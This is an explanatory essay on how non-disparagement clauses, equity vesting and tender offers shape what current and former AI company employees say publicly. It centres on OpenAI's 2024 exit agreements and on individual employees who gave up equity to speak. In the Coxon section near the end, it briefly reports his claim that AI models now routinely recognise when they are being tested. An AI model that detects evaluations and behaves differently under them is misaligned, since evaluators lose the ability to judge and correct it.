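# Non-disparagement agreements, forfeited equity and the testimony of AI company employees

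## The contracts and shares that bind an AI company's employees

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids someone from criticising a company, even when the criticism is true and based on public information. Employers in many industries use these clauses, mostly in settlements and severance deals. They became a public issue in AI in May 2024, when leaked documents showed that OpenAI had threatened to take away departing employees' shares unless they signed one, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. OpenAI dropped the terms within days. Some employees had already refused to sign. Others have since left AI companies before their shares vested, or broken a contract by speaking out.

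Employees' testimony matters because outsiders can check little for themselves. By May 2025, twelve AI companies had published a safety framework, a set of rules meant to keep the risks of their most capable systems at an acceptable level. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the people who carry out a framework know far more about whether the company follows it than almost anyone else, including senior managers, the board and employees on other projects. They propose outside reviewers as a remedy, but list self-censorship by employees among the obstacles those reviewers would face.

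Much therefore depends on what current and former employees are willing to say in public. Outsiders have to judge who is staying silent because they would lose too much by speaking, and whom to believe among those who do speak. The two questions are connected, because when critics have more to lose, fewer of them speak and those who do seem more serious. Making progress on either question requires knowing what employees stand to lose, and a large part of that is shares in the company.

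### Shares that the holder cannot sell at will

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company. Employees usually receive their first grant when they join. Some grants are stock options, which give the right to buy shares later at a price fixed when the option is granted (the exercise price). Others are restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares once the employee has met certain conditions.

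The main condition is length of service. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments, and an employee who leaves loses whatever has not vested. Many grants also have a cliff, a first date before which nothing vests. Under a grant of 4,800 units over four years with a one-year cliff, an employee who resigns after eleven months leaves with nothing. After twelve months she would have 1,200 units, and each further month adds 100. If she resigns after thirty months, she leaves with 3,000 vested units and loses the other 1,800.

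Companies can also make employees' shares depend on conditions other than length of service. Most restricted stock units at Anthropic required both four years of service and the company's stock-market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026). Before the listing, an employee could have worked all four years without owning any shares from such a grant.

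For years OpenAI granted employees profit participation units, which Sherwood News distinguishes from ordinary stock units and options. Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* describes them as essentially a right to future profits. *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide from the wealth adviser Aspiriant, explains that holders pay nothing to exercise the units. Holders cash them in by selling them to investors. OpenAI's newer grants are restricted stock units.

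Employees of a private company cannot easily turn vested equity into money. They generally have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy from holders of its equity and sets the date and terms. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, notes that its ordinary shares had no public market until then. In OpenAI's sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank in late 2024, roughly 400 current and former employees stood to sell at $210 a share, and only people who had received their equity more than two years earlier qualified, Fortune (2024) reported. The next large tender offer, in October 2025, had a limit of $30 million per person. About 75 people reached it, and more than 600 sellers received about $6.6 billion in total, according to Negi's *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained*. In April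 2026, Anthropic held a tender offer for selected shareholders, including current and former employees, who sold about $4.66 billion of stock at $25.91 a share, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026).

A private AI company can keep financial leverage over employees for years after they leave, whereas an ordinary employer has little left to withhold once it has paid the last salary. A former employee with several million dollars in vested equity cannot spend it until the company invites her to sell, and the company can exclude her from a sale without taking the equity away. In documents that Vox reviewed in 2024, OpenAI threatened to do this to a departing employee who had declined to sign an exit agreement. A company that never makes the threat has the same power, and a cautious former employee may behave as if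 the company might use it.

This power lasts only while the company stays private. A leaver who misses a tender offer still owns the equity and can sell it on the stock exchange if the company ever lists. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. That was more than three times the April price, so a shareholder who sold nothing in April came out well ahead. But nobody could count on that in April, and a person with most of her wealth in one private company has good reason to want to sell some of her shares.

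A stock market listing brings another restriction, the lock-up, which is an agreement not to sell shares for a set time afterwards. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff, except the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to 35% more after the company's 2026 results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* adds that the first stage also covers former employees. Publishing the schedule in advance seems to leave the company much less room to single out a critic. OpenAI's former employees have not reached this stage, since the company will stay private for some months more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

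### Three promises that go by one name

An employee might sign an unwelcome agreement because of her shares. People often use "NDA" for three different promises that such an agreement might contain.

A confidentiality clause, or NDA, forbids an employee to reveal the company's non-public information, whether or not it is critical of the company. Technology companies routinely ask new employees to sign one to protect trade secrets and customers' data. The non-disparagement clause tends to come when an employee leaves, as part of a general release. In this document, the employee gives up legal claims against the company, for instance over unpaid wages or discrimination, usually in return for severance pay. A third promise is to keep quiet about the agreement itself. Under OpenAI's old exit agreement, even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach, according to the Vox reporting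 quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company believing that its safety work was short of computing power. She has internal figures showing that her team asked for 1,000 chips for a set of experiments and got 200. Publishing them would breach her confidentiality clause because they are not public. The clause would also stop her from publishing the figures if the team had received all 1,000 chips and she wanted to praise the company. The non-disparagement clause forbids only the critical version. If the company released her from that clause alone, she still could not publish the figures.

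Suppose she leaves the figures out and argues only from public information. The company once publicly promised to reserve a share of its computing power for safety. Its safety teams have since published little that needed much computing power, and two of their leaders have resigned with complaints. She concludes that the company gave the safety work too little computing power. The confidentiality clause doesn't cover this argument, because she has revealed nothing confidential, but the non-disparagement clause forbids it even if every sentence is true. For someone already under a confidentiality clause, a non-disparagement clause adds a ban on criticism based on public facts.

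Readers would give her article more weight than one a stranger wrote from the same facts, because they would assume that she had seen the internal figures and would not argue this way if the figures pointed in the other direction. For the same reason, it is hard in practice to observe the line between the two clauses. If she writes "Having worked there, I find this plausible," she discloses no number, but readers still learn something about the numbers.

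A former employee may decide to write nothing about the company, and a journalist may ask her why. If she has promised to keep her non-disparagement agreement secret, she cannot say that she signed one, and the journalist cannot tell her apart from a colleague who left content. Her silence would hardly mislead anyone if she were allowed to explain it, but without an explanation it looks like satisfaction.

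No contract can validly forbid a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from retaliation. That probably doesn't help our researcher, because a company that gives its safety team 200 chips instead of 1,000 may well have broken no law.

### Four costs of speaking

A former employee who publishes criticism despite a non-disparagement agreement may lose vested equity, which she has already earned. This can happen only if a contract lets the company cancel the equity or if the company controls when she can sell it. Former employees who have sold all their equity don't face this risk.

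Leaving before equity vests is also expensive, but the company does not impose the loss as a punishment. Employees lose the same amount whatever their reason for leaving and whether or not they later criticize the company, so the loss gives them no reason to keep quiet once they have left. The prospect of it discourages current employees from speaking out, because few people can attack their employer in public and keep the job.

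On 30 September 2026 holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to Khaleej Times. The unvested remainder, some $46 billion, averages nearly $9 million for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees. This average indicates only the order of magnitude, because the filing does not show who holds what and the earliest hires have by far the cheapest options. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, told CNN that the prospect of such gains had deterred people from leaving Anthropic, according to 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report. He pointed to the very low turnover, which could equally be explained by staff simply liking their work there.

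A company can claim damages for a breach of confidentiality or non-disparagement even from someone who never held equity. That person might win and still have spent years and a great deal of money on the case. But suing a former employee over a safety complaint publicizes the complaint, which gives the company some reason to hold back.

A company can retaliate informally against a former employee who speaks out, without relying on any contract. It may lose interest in joint research with her, hold her to its confidentiality rules more strictly than it holds others, or make life harder for her friends who still work there. Other employers may see her as a risk. Informal retaliation is the hardest of these penalties to prove, and it also affects people who never worked for the company, such as an outside researcher who depends on access to its models.

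A company that deletes its non-disparagement clause removes one ground for a lawsuit and any forfeiture that depended on the clause. Employees who speak out can still lose unvested equity, and the confidentiality clause still binds them. Outsiders can see some of these risks more easily than others. Someone who knows roughly when a person joined and left can guess at their unvested equity, but has no record of a working relationship that cooled.

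### The likelihood ratio

How far a statement or a silence should move an outsider's opinion depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a man wonders whether his neighbours are on holiday, and sees that their car is gone. When the family is away, the car is gone nine times in ten (they sometimes take the train). When they are at home, it is gone three times in ten, because somebody is out on an errand. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, which is 3. He multiplies the odds he would have given before he looked by this ratio. If he thought there was a one in five chance of a holiday, his odds were 1 to 4. The missing car makes them 3 to 4, or a chance of about 43%. He should now think a holiday is much more likely than he did before, but still less likely than not.

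A car in the drive would also have been evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.7, or one seventh, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 1 to 28, a chance of about 3%.

Both halves of the ratio matter. If errands took the car out nine times in ten, the ratio would be 1 and the man would learn nothing from the empty drive, even though the family reliably drives to its holidays. He also learns nothing more from a second passer-by's report of the same empty drive, but a heap of newspapers on the doorstep would be new evidence.

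A former employee's silence is reassuring to the extent that a worried employee would probably have spoken. If a contract keeps worried and contented leavers equally quiet, the likelihood ratio is 1 and an outsider can infer nothing about the company from their silence. When a statement cost its author a fortune, its weight as evidence depends on how much more often people pay such a price for a true claim than for a false one. Few people do so, but that alone does not show whether the claim is true.

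## OpenAI's exit agreements and their withdrawal in 2024

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's main safety team, resigned. Outsiders wondered why so few former employees would talk about the company. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) explained that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it for the rest of their lives. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

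Piper published the documents themselves five days later, again in Vox. They show how OpenAI turned a routine exit form into a lifelong promise not to disparage the company.

### How a general release came to include silence

The pressure to sign came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Vox found that, under these documents, former employees lost their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. Somebody who read that on joining might not have worried, because most people who leave on decent terms have no legal claims they want to pursue.

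When she left, OpenAI sent her a separation letter that repeated the condition in plain language. She was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" if she wanted to keep her units. She saw the release only then, and it went far beyond legal claims. In it she promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party, with no end date, and to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". She also accepted liability for all damages OpenAI might incur if she broke these promises. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this liability had no limit, so a single critical blog post could in principle cost its author more than she owned.

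Readers disagreed about how much the agreement forbade. Signers promised not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers and investors. The LessWrong post treats this as a ban on anything that might make the company less valuable, which could include supporting a new regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the clause only stopped people from stealing the company's business relationships. His reading fits the words better, since they concern relationships with particular groups and do not mention the company's value.

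The agreement also limited the ban on disparagement to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Beth Barnes, who signed the agreement and now leads research at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, assumed that OpenAI could not possibly mean to sue someone over a true and reasonable remark. A more nervous signer could hardly count on that, because a well-argued warning that a company neglects safety does harm its reputation, and the company's lawyers could always claim that the author had intended the harm.

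It is also doubtful that the agreement was a valid contract. A contract normally needs consideration, meaning that each side gives the other something of value. OpenAI offered departing employees no severance pay, only the equity they had already earned. Business Insider explained that start-up employees accept relatively low salaries in the hope that their equity will one day be worth a lot. Threatening vested equity is therefore close to threatening to take back wages. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual". *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reports another lawyer's view that the agreement looked invalid, both because OpenAI gave nothing new in return and because contract law does not let one side surprise the other.

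OpenAI could have replied that letting a leaver keep her units gave her something of value, because they had carried the 60-day condition from the start. But the condition mentioned only a general release, and few people would expect that phrase to include a lifelong ban on criticism. A professional drafter of employment agreements approached Mowshowitz to argue that OpenAI's terms were mostly standard. The drafter thought that anyone who takes equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, and that people who sign without a lawyer have themselves to blame. But even the drafter would not defend stretching a release of claims into a permanent and secret ban on criticism.

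An invalid contract can still keep people quiet, because a former employee would have had to break it and win in court to find out that it was invalid, with most of her wealth at stake.

### Seven days, and a second threat

In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the equity papers allowed 60. One employee asked for another week to study them, and a company representative said the release had to be signed within seven days. When a second employee asked for two more weeks, the company replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that it was "just doing things by the book".

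A week is very little time to find a lawyer and get advice on a long set of linked documents. The drafter who spoke to Mowshowitz called seven days highly unusual and thought 21 was more typical. Most former employees gave in. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI always extended the deadline when people pushed back, which suggests the limit mattered mainly to those who did not.

One man refused to sign the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers. It no longer claimed that it could cancel his units, but it threatened that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", which would have left him with units worth a fortune that he could not sell.

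Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI changed its approach because its claim to take back vested equity was legally weak. Its control over sales was legally stronger, because the incorporation documents gave the company absolute discretion over who could take part in a tender offer. They also allowed it to reduce the vested equity of anyone it had dismissed to zero. Mowshowitz also mentions a claimed right to buy back units at "fair market value", which OpenAI officially put at $0. Former employees told Piper that it was hard to feel reassured when OpenAI retreated from one of these powers, because it had so many others.

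OpenAI added these elements over several years:

- **The promise not to criticise** dates from 2017 at the latest, according to the LessWrong post. OpenAI was then still a non-profit. One person who worked there in 2017 had signed such an agreement, including the duty to keep it secret, with no equity at stake.
- **The threat to vested equity** dates from 2019, according to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Staff who left earlier had no equity to lose.
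- **The incorporation documents** that Vox obtained carry the date 10 April 2023.
- **The seven-day limit** appears in an email from the spring of 2024. The threat about tender offers followed one employee's refusal to sign, and Vox gives no date for it.

OpenAI did not impose the agreement on everyone. Geoffrey Irving and Remco Zwetsloot, former employees who went on to work in AI policy and safety, said they never signed it.

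### Six days in May

Piper's first report appeared on Friday 17 May. OpenAI told her that it would not take equity from people who refused to sign, and said, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X the next day that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about possible equity cancellation, which "should never have been something we had in any documents". He said that he had not known about it but should have, and that this was one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed while running OpenAI. He added that the company was already changing its exit documents.

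Vox's sources said the report caused a firestorm inside the company. In a message to employees, which was leaked to Vox, Kwon acknowledged that the provision had been there since 2019 and wrote that the team had caught it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he wrote.

Meanwhile, Piper was reading the incorporation documents that OpenAI had cited as the source of its authority. She checked the signature page to see who had set up the arrangement, and all three signatures were Altman's.

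She published this on Wednesday 22 May, with other signed papers. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice-president of people, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement with the lifelong promise. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman knowing. OpenAI did not answer directly, but Kwon apologised to former staff for their distress and said the company had been working to fix the problem as quickly as possible.

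That evening OpenAI gave Vox a fuller statement, saying it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from those they had already signed, unless the clause was mutual. It repeated that it had never taken vested equity, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", and apologised for not changing the language sooner.

OpenAI has a fair defence. Vox reported threats to cancel equity but no instance of OpenAI carrying one out. Altman apologised within a day of the first report. The company also wrote to hundreds of former employees to release them from the clause, when it could have dropped it only for future leavers. Piper herself called the release a huge step forward.

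But OpenAI had little need to cancel anyone's equity if the threat was enough to make most people sign. Altman's assurance also didn't cover tender offers, so it would have been true even if OpenAI had barred a critic from every sale. When Vox asked about this, a spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". Mowshowitz objects that this protects only people who join a competitor, not those who refuse to sign or who criticise the company. Piper wanted OpenAI to commit to not excluding anyone for either reason.

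### What the executives knew

Gizmodo concluded from the leaked papers that Altman probably had known about the threat to equity. His signature alone is weak evidence of that because, as chief executive, he would have had to sign the holding company's incorporation documents whether or not he had read every clause. The content of the clauses is better evidence. Mowshowitz argues that a power to cancel vested equity is so abnormal that lawyers would not add it to a company's documents without consulting the people in charge. That seems right as a rule, although it doesn't show which executive they consulted.

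Kwon and Lightcap would find it harder than Altman to claim they did not know about the terms. Altman's clauses were among many others in a set of corporate documents, whereas the letter Kwon signed had the condition in one plain sentence, and the lifelong promise was a central part of the agreement Lightcap signed. Staff may have added the two men's signatures to a standard form each time somebody left, but one would still expect an executive to have read the form once.

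Mowshowitz quotes another argument that Altman must have known OpenAI had some hold over departing employees, because nearly all of them signed and people do not usually give up the right to criticise a former employer for nothing. This works only if he knew that they were signing such promises and that OpenAI was paying them nothing extra to do so. His apology was about the threat to equity, and he did not claim to be unaware of the non-disparagement clause.

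Altman's defenders argued that a shrewd man would not knowingly have risked contracts so bad that they were almost certain to be exposed. Mowshowitz no longer gives such arguments much weight, because clever people often do things that turn out to be stupid. It is also doubtful that exposure was almost certain. The threat to equity stayed out of the news for about five years, and might have stayed out longer if Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, had signed as most of his colleagues did.

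The dates are more awkward for OpenAI than the signatures. According to Mowshowitz, the company said it noticed the problem in February 2024 and began updating its papers in April. Kwon's "month ago" also points to April, so he may have meant the start of the updates. Yet one of the exit agreements that Piper published, dated 29 April and signed by Lightcap, still contained the lifelong ban and the secrecy clause. Whatever Altman had read in 2023, OpenAI was still using the old terms about two months after it had, by its own account, recognised that they were wrong. It could have stopped sending the emails about seven-day deadlines without redrafting anything.

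The dispute came up again in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a declaration filed in April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements and about his part in them. Markov's account carries some weight because he risked a penalty if he knowingly lied to the court, but by then he worked for a competitor. As an employee, he was also in a much better position to know what Altman told staff than what Altman had read before signing.

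Whether OpenAI's leaders meant to silence former employees matters for predicting what the company would do next. If they did, they would have had a motive to use their other powers once this clause was gone, whereas former employees had less to fear from those powers if the leaders had just overlooked a bad clause. A departing employee with a week to sign could not tell whether the clause was deliberate, and it threatened her equity either way.

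### The release emails

OpenAI began writing to former employees within days. CNBC saw one version of the message, which Mowshowitz quotes. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that the recipient might have heard when she left that she had to sign a release with a non-disparagement provision to keep her vested units. OpenAI said it had not cancelled them and would not do so, whether or not she had signed.

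Former employees compared their emails in the comments on the LessWrong post and found that the wording varied. Some were told that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". That covers the whole agreement, including the duty to keep it secret, but OpenAI could change its intentions. The person who had worked there in 2017 was told that OpenAI was "releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". A non-solicitation provision bars former employees from recruiting their old colleagues. This release is a firmer commitment, but it leaves the secrecy clause in place.

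Because of this difference, the 2017 employee could not announce that he was free to criticise OpenAI without revealing an agreement he was still obliged to keep secret. When he realised this, he wrote to the company's human resources department for permission and got it. He thought he might have been unusually cautious, but he would have hesitated to tell anyone if he had not asked.

Barnes doubted whether the emails had any legal effect. Her agreement allowed changes only in a document that both sides had signed, and she had received an informal email. Mowshowitz adds that the former employees had given OpenAI nothing in return for the release, and that it was unclear whether the sender had the authority to grant it. These worries are reasonable, but the risk of a lawsuit must have been small by then. Courts sometimes hold a company to a promise that people have relied on, and OpenAI had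 made this one to hundreds of people and to the press. Barnes thought that suing someone for reasonable criticism about safety would be entirely against the company's interests.

The messages did nothing about tender offers. Mowshowitz's advice to anyone who still held OpenAI equity was to sell it at the next opportunity.

OpenAI also kept its mutual agreements in force, in which the company and the departing employee each promise not to disparage the other. It may have treated these differently because releasing only the employee would have left the company bound by its own promise while she was free to attack it, and cancelling both promises would have removed a protection she might have wanted. But people who can negotiate such terms tend to be senior. Piper wrote under the LessWrong post that Sutskever had a mutual agreement and that Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had come from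 OpenAI, probably did too. The exception therefore seems to have covered a small number of people who knew a great deal.

### How many people OpenAI released

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, but only five had publicly reported a release. The post raised the suspicion that OpenAI had not written to everyone. A reader of *OpenAI Fallout* suggested that the company could be releasing some people to get favourable headlines while keeping its most dangerous critics silent by quietly leaving out the prominent safety researchers, who would not be able to complain.

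The post proposed a test modelled on the warrant canary, which some companies that hold customers' data use. The American government can demand such data and forbid a company to reveal the demand, so these companies publish a statement that they have never received such a demand and delete it if they do. Under the proposed test, former OpenAI employees who were free to speak would say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others conspicuous.

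The method works only if most released people announce their release. Suppose that OpenAI had released everyone and that one person in a hundred announced it. A released person would then have a 99% chance of staying silent, compared with 100% for someone still under the clause. The likelihood ratio is 1.01, so silence would be almost no evidence that a person was still bound. The actual test was about that weak, with five announcements among perhaps 500 signers.

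The test also raised some false alarms. The post had listed former OpenAI employees in leading AI policy and safety testing positions who might still be under the agreement, but four of them were not. Irving, Zwetsloot and Chris Painter, METR's head of policy, had never signed it, and OpenAI had released Barnes. Five other names stayed on the list.

Piper said in the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she was confident the release had been wide. She had spoken to around half a dozen former employees before the emails went out, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. They had nothing obvious in common that would have led the company to pick them out. Many others had since confirmed that they were released too. Nobody had told her that OpenAI had left them out, although she was an obvious person to tell and offered an encrypted way to do it.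 She knew of no one who had signed after 2019 and received no email, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not reliably get one, but OpenAI released those who asked. She also thought that breaking the promise would have gained the company little and been hard to hide.

Her sample is small, but if OpenAI had released only half of the signers, chosen at random, the chance that all six of her contacts would be among them would have been one in 64. Her evidence is stronger because the contacts were not a random selection. They were willing to talk to a critical journalist, and a company that wanted to keep its critics quiet would have been especially likely to leave them out.

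Six contacts are too few to rule out some exceptions. If OpenAI had released 95% of signers, all six would still have been among them about three times in four. One sceptic in the discussion retreated to this narrower doubt, and worried mainly about a few key people in policy and safety testing. The sceptic argued that an active promise not to criticise OpenAI would seem to disqualify someone from such work, so anyone free of it had a strong reason to say so. Piper replied that most people do not make public statements of this kind. The cases of Irving, Painter and Zwetsloot support her reply, since outsiders suspected them even though they had been free all along.

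## Employees who gave up equity or risked a breach to speak

Most people who left OpenAI under the old terms signed the exit agreement. A few people there, and at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have accepted losses or risks that their colleagues avoided. Only some of them can accurately be described as researchers who gave up a fortune to warn the public. Someone who turns down $1 million because it requires a promise of silence has given up the money in order to speak. Losing unvested shares is different, because anyone who resigns early loses them, whether or not they plan to speak.

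### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress and resigned in April 2024. His posts that month explained why he had left but did not mention the exit agreement, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies. On 11 May he revealed in a LessWrong comment that he had refused to sign it.

He thought the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, though he said it was unclear how to value it. He later told the New York Times it was worth roughly $1.7 million, while TIME put it at about $2 million. At an 85% share, those figures would leave the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000 without the equity.

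All of this equity had vested, so he was risking most of his family's savings. In a statement on 4 June, he wrote that the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI had made clear that he would lose the equity within 60 days if he refused to sign. He and his wife thought hard about it. He then told the company that he could not sign because he considered the policy unethical, and OpenAI accepted his decision.

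A lawyer might have given Kokotajlo better odds of keeping his equity. He was commenting in a discussion where a LessWrong user, simeon_c, had suggested that people who fund AI safety work should repay part of his loss, to reward him and encourage others to refuse. Another reader thought the money might be better spent on a lawsuit, because an attempt to take back vested equity would probably fail in court. But Kokotajlo had decided before anyone offered to share the cost, and he wrote of the equity as already given up. The full $1.7 million is therefore a fair measure of what he was willing to pay, even if his real chance of losing it was lower than he believed.

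Kokotajlo very probably kept his equity. Even if he left on 1 April, his 60 days to sign ran until the end of May, and OpenAI changed its policy before then. The company contacted him within three hours of Kelsey Piper's first article on 17 May, according to AIWI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May the company told former employees their vested units were safe even if they had not signed. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented Kokotajlo without charge, then wrote a CNN article that treated the equity as restored.

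Kokotajlo does not seem to have confirmed this in public. Keeping the units also did not guarantee that he could sell them. CNBC reported that in at least two past tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell $10 million. He could have sold his whole stake under the $2 million limit, but only if OpenAI invited him to take part. AIWI's case study describes the equity as forfeited, while The New York Times wrote, more cautiously, that he had been prepared to forfeit it.

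Kokotajlo wrote in May that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI in the future, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. At that point he believed he had given up most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign the non-disparagement agreement.

Some readers of the LessWrong discussion wondered whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. One commenter replied that signing could have kept him from his most useful work, because a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably rule a person out of leading roles in AI safety, and especially in policy. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, and that job would have been awkward if he could not say anything unfavourable about one of the leading companies.

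In June he told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do anything a human can. He put the chance of its arrival by 2027 at 50%, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. The exit agreement would have forbidden the remark about recklessness, but it would probably have allowed the two forecasts as long as he did not blame OpenAI for the danger.

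OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board meant to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo also said he had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the unreleased model GPT-4. Microsoft denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model.

His refusal to sign protected him less here, because the confidentiality clause he had accepted when he joined still bound him. An account of what colleagues told him about an unreleased model looks much more like confidential information than his general complaint about recklessness does.

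### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner worked on the same OpenAI safety team as Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike until the company fired him in 2024. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the company fired him just before his vesting cliff, when close to $1 million in equity was at stake. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents, and he refused.

Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's secrets were poorly protected against foreign spies, and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. He says the company reprimanded him for it and later told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of just warning him. By his account, the official reason was a leak. He had sent a planning document to outside researchers months earlier, and he says he had first removed the confidential parts. He says OpenAI objected to a line about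 preparing for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028, and that this date was already part of his team's public mission.

Aschenbrenner's equity had not vested, so OpenAI was offering him something he would not otherwise get, whereas it had asked Kokotajlo to sign for something he had already earned. Aschenbrenner's offer was much closer to an ordinary severance deal. In a podcast interview with McKenzie, *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, Piper said that companies quite often pay departing employees to promise not to criticise them, although she disapproves of the practice. Aschenbrenner's contract would also have been harder to challenge in court, because OpenAI would have given him something new in return for his promise.

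Aschenbrenner could therefore be surer than Kokotajlo that refusing would cost him the money. A court might have stopped OpenAI from cancelling vested units, but Aschenbrenner had no obvious right to unvested ones unless he could show that his dismissal was unlawful. OpenAI's message of 23 May did not help him because it covered only vested equity. If his account is right, he gave up nearly $1 million and did not get it back.

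Signing would also have meant giving up his legal claims against OpenAI, and he may have wanted to protect those as well as his freedom to criticise. Someone who thinks his employer fired him on a pretext has an obvious reason to keep such claims, even if he never plans to speak to a journalist. Kokotajlo's motive is clearer, because he resigned and said that he wanted to stay free to criticise.

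In the Patel interview, Aschenbrenner described his dismissal and also made a criticism of OpenAI that the exit agreement would have forbidden. He said the company had broken its promise to give his team 20% of its computing power, a promise that had helped recruit many of the people who worked there.

### Jacob Coxon and Ivan Vendrov

On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, told Axios that he had quit Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked there for four months and that employees' first shares vested after six. By then, his resignation posts on X had drawn more than 115 million views.

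There is no published estimate of what Coxon lost. The Axios headline that he "gave up his equity" makes leaving in September sound more expensive than it probably was. If his grant vested evenly over the four years usual at Anthropic, two more months would have brought him one eighth of it. He would still have lost the other seven eighths by resigning in November. Even an eighth may have been worth a lot, because Anthropic listed on the stock exchange that month.

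Coxon could be certain that he would lose the equity, because the loss followed automatically from his leaving date. But giving it up did not make him legally freer to speak. According to AIWI, Anthropic had removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements in 2024, so he could probably have collected his first shares, resigned and published the same posts.

Leaving early let him speak two months sooner, which matters if he is right that the industry is approaching an "endgame" without enough confidence that anyone can control the technology. It also let him answer people who suspect that AI researchers exaggerate the power of their systems to impress investors. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

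He still held equity in his previous employer, OpenAI. Mint reports that his posts accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives". Anthropic had no shares of his to withhold, but OpenAI was still private and could influence when he sold his shares. Criticizing OpenAI therefore carried a financial risk that criticizing Anthropic did not, although OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested equity reduced that risk.

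Coxon said little that depended on confidential facts. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what it would do later, under more pressure to race. He also said, as an everyday fact of the work, that AI models now routinely recognise when researchers are testing them. He called for more coordination between companies and suggested that a temporary pause might be necessary.

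Ivan Vendrov left Anthropic in April 2023, after about eight months and before any of his equity had vested. He later wrote an essay about his time there, *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*. According to NDTV's summary of his account, he had come to doubt that the work matched the company's mission. Anthropic was putting effort into products such as automated customer support to pay for bigger models, and he was not convinced that its approach to safety would still work as those models grew. He could not win the arguments with his colleagues and became very unhappy.

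The day after Vendrov quit, a friend called it "pretty hardcore" that he hadn't even waited for the vesting cliff, taking the loss as a sign of strong conviction. Vendrov writes that his mind had been so full of other things that he had not thought about equity in all his time at the company.

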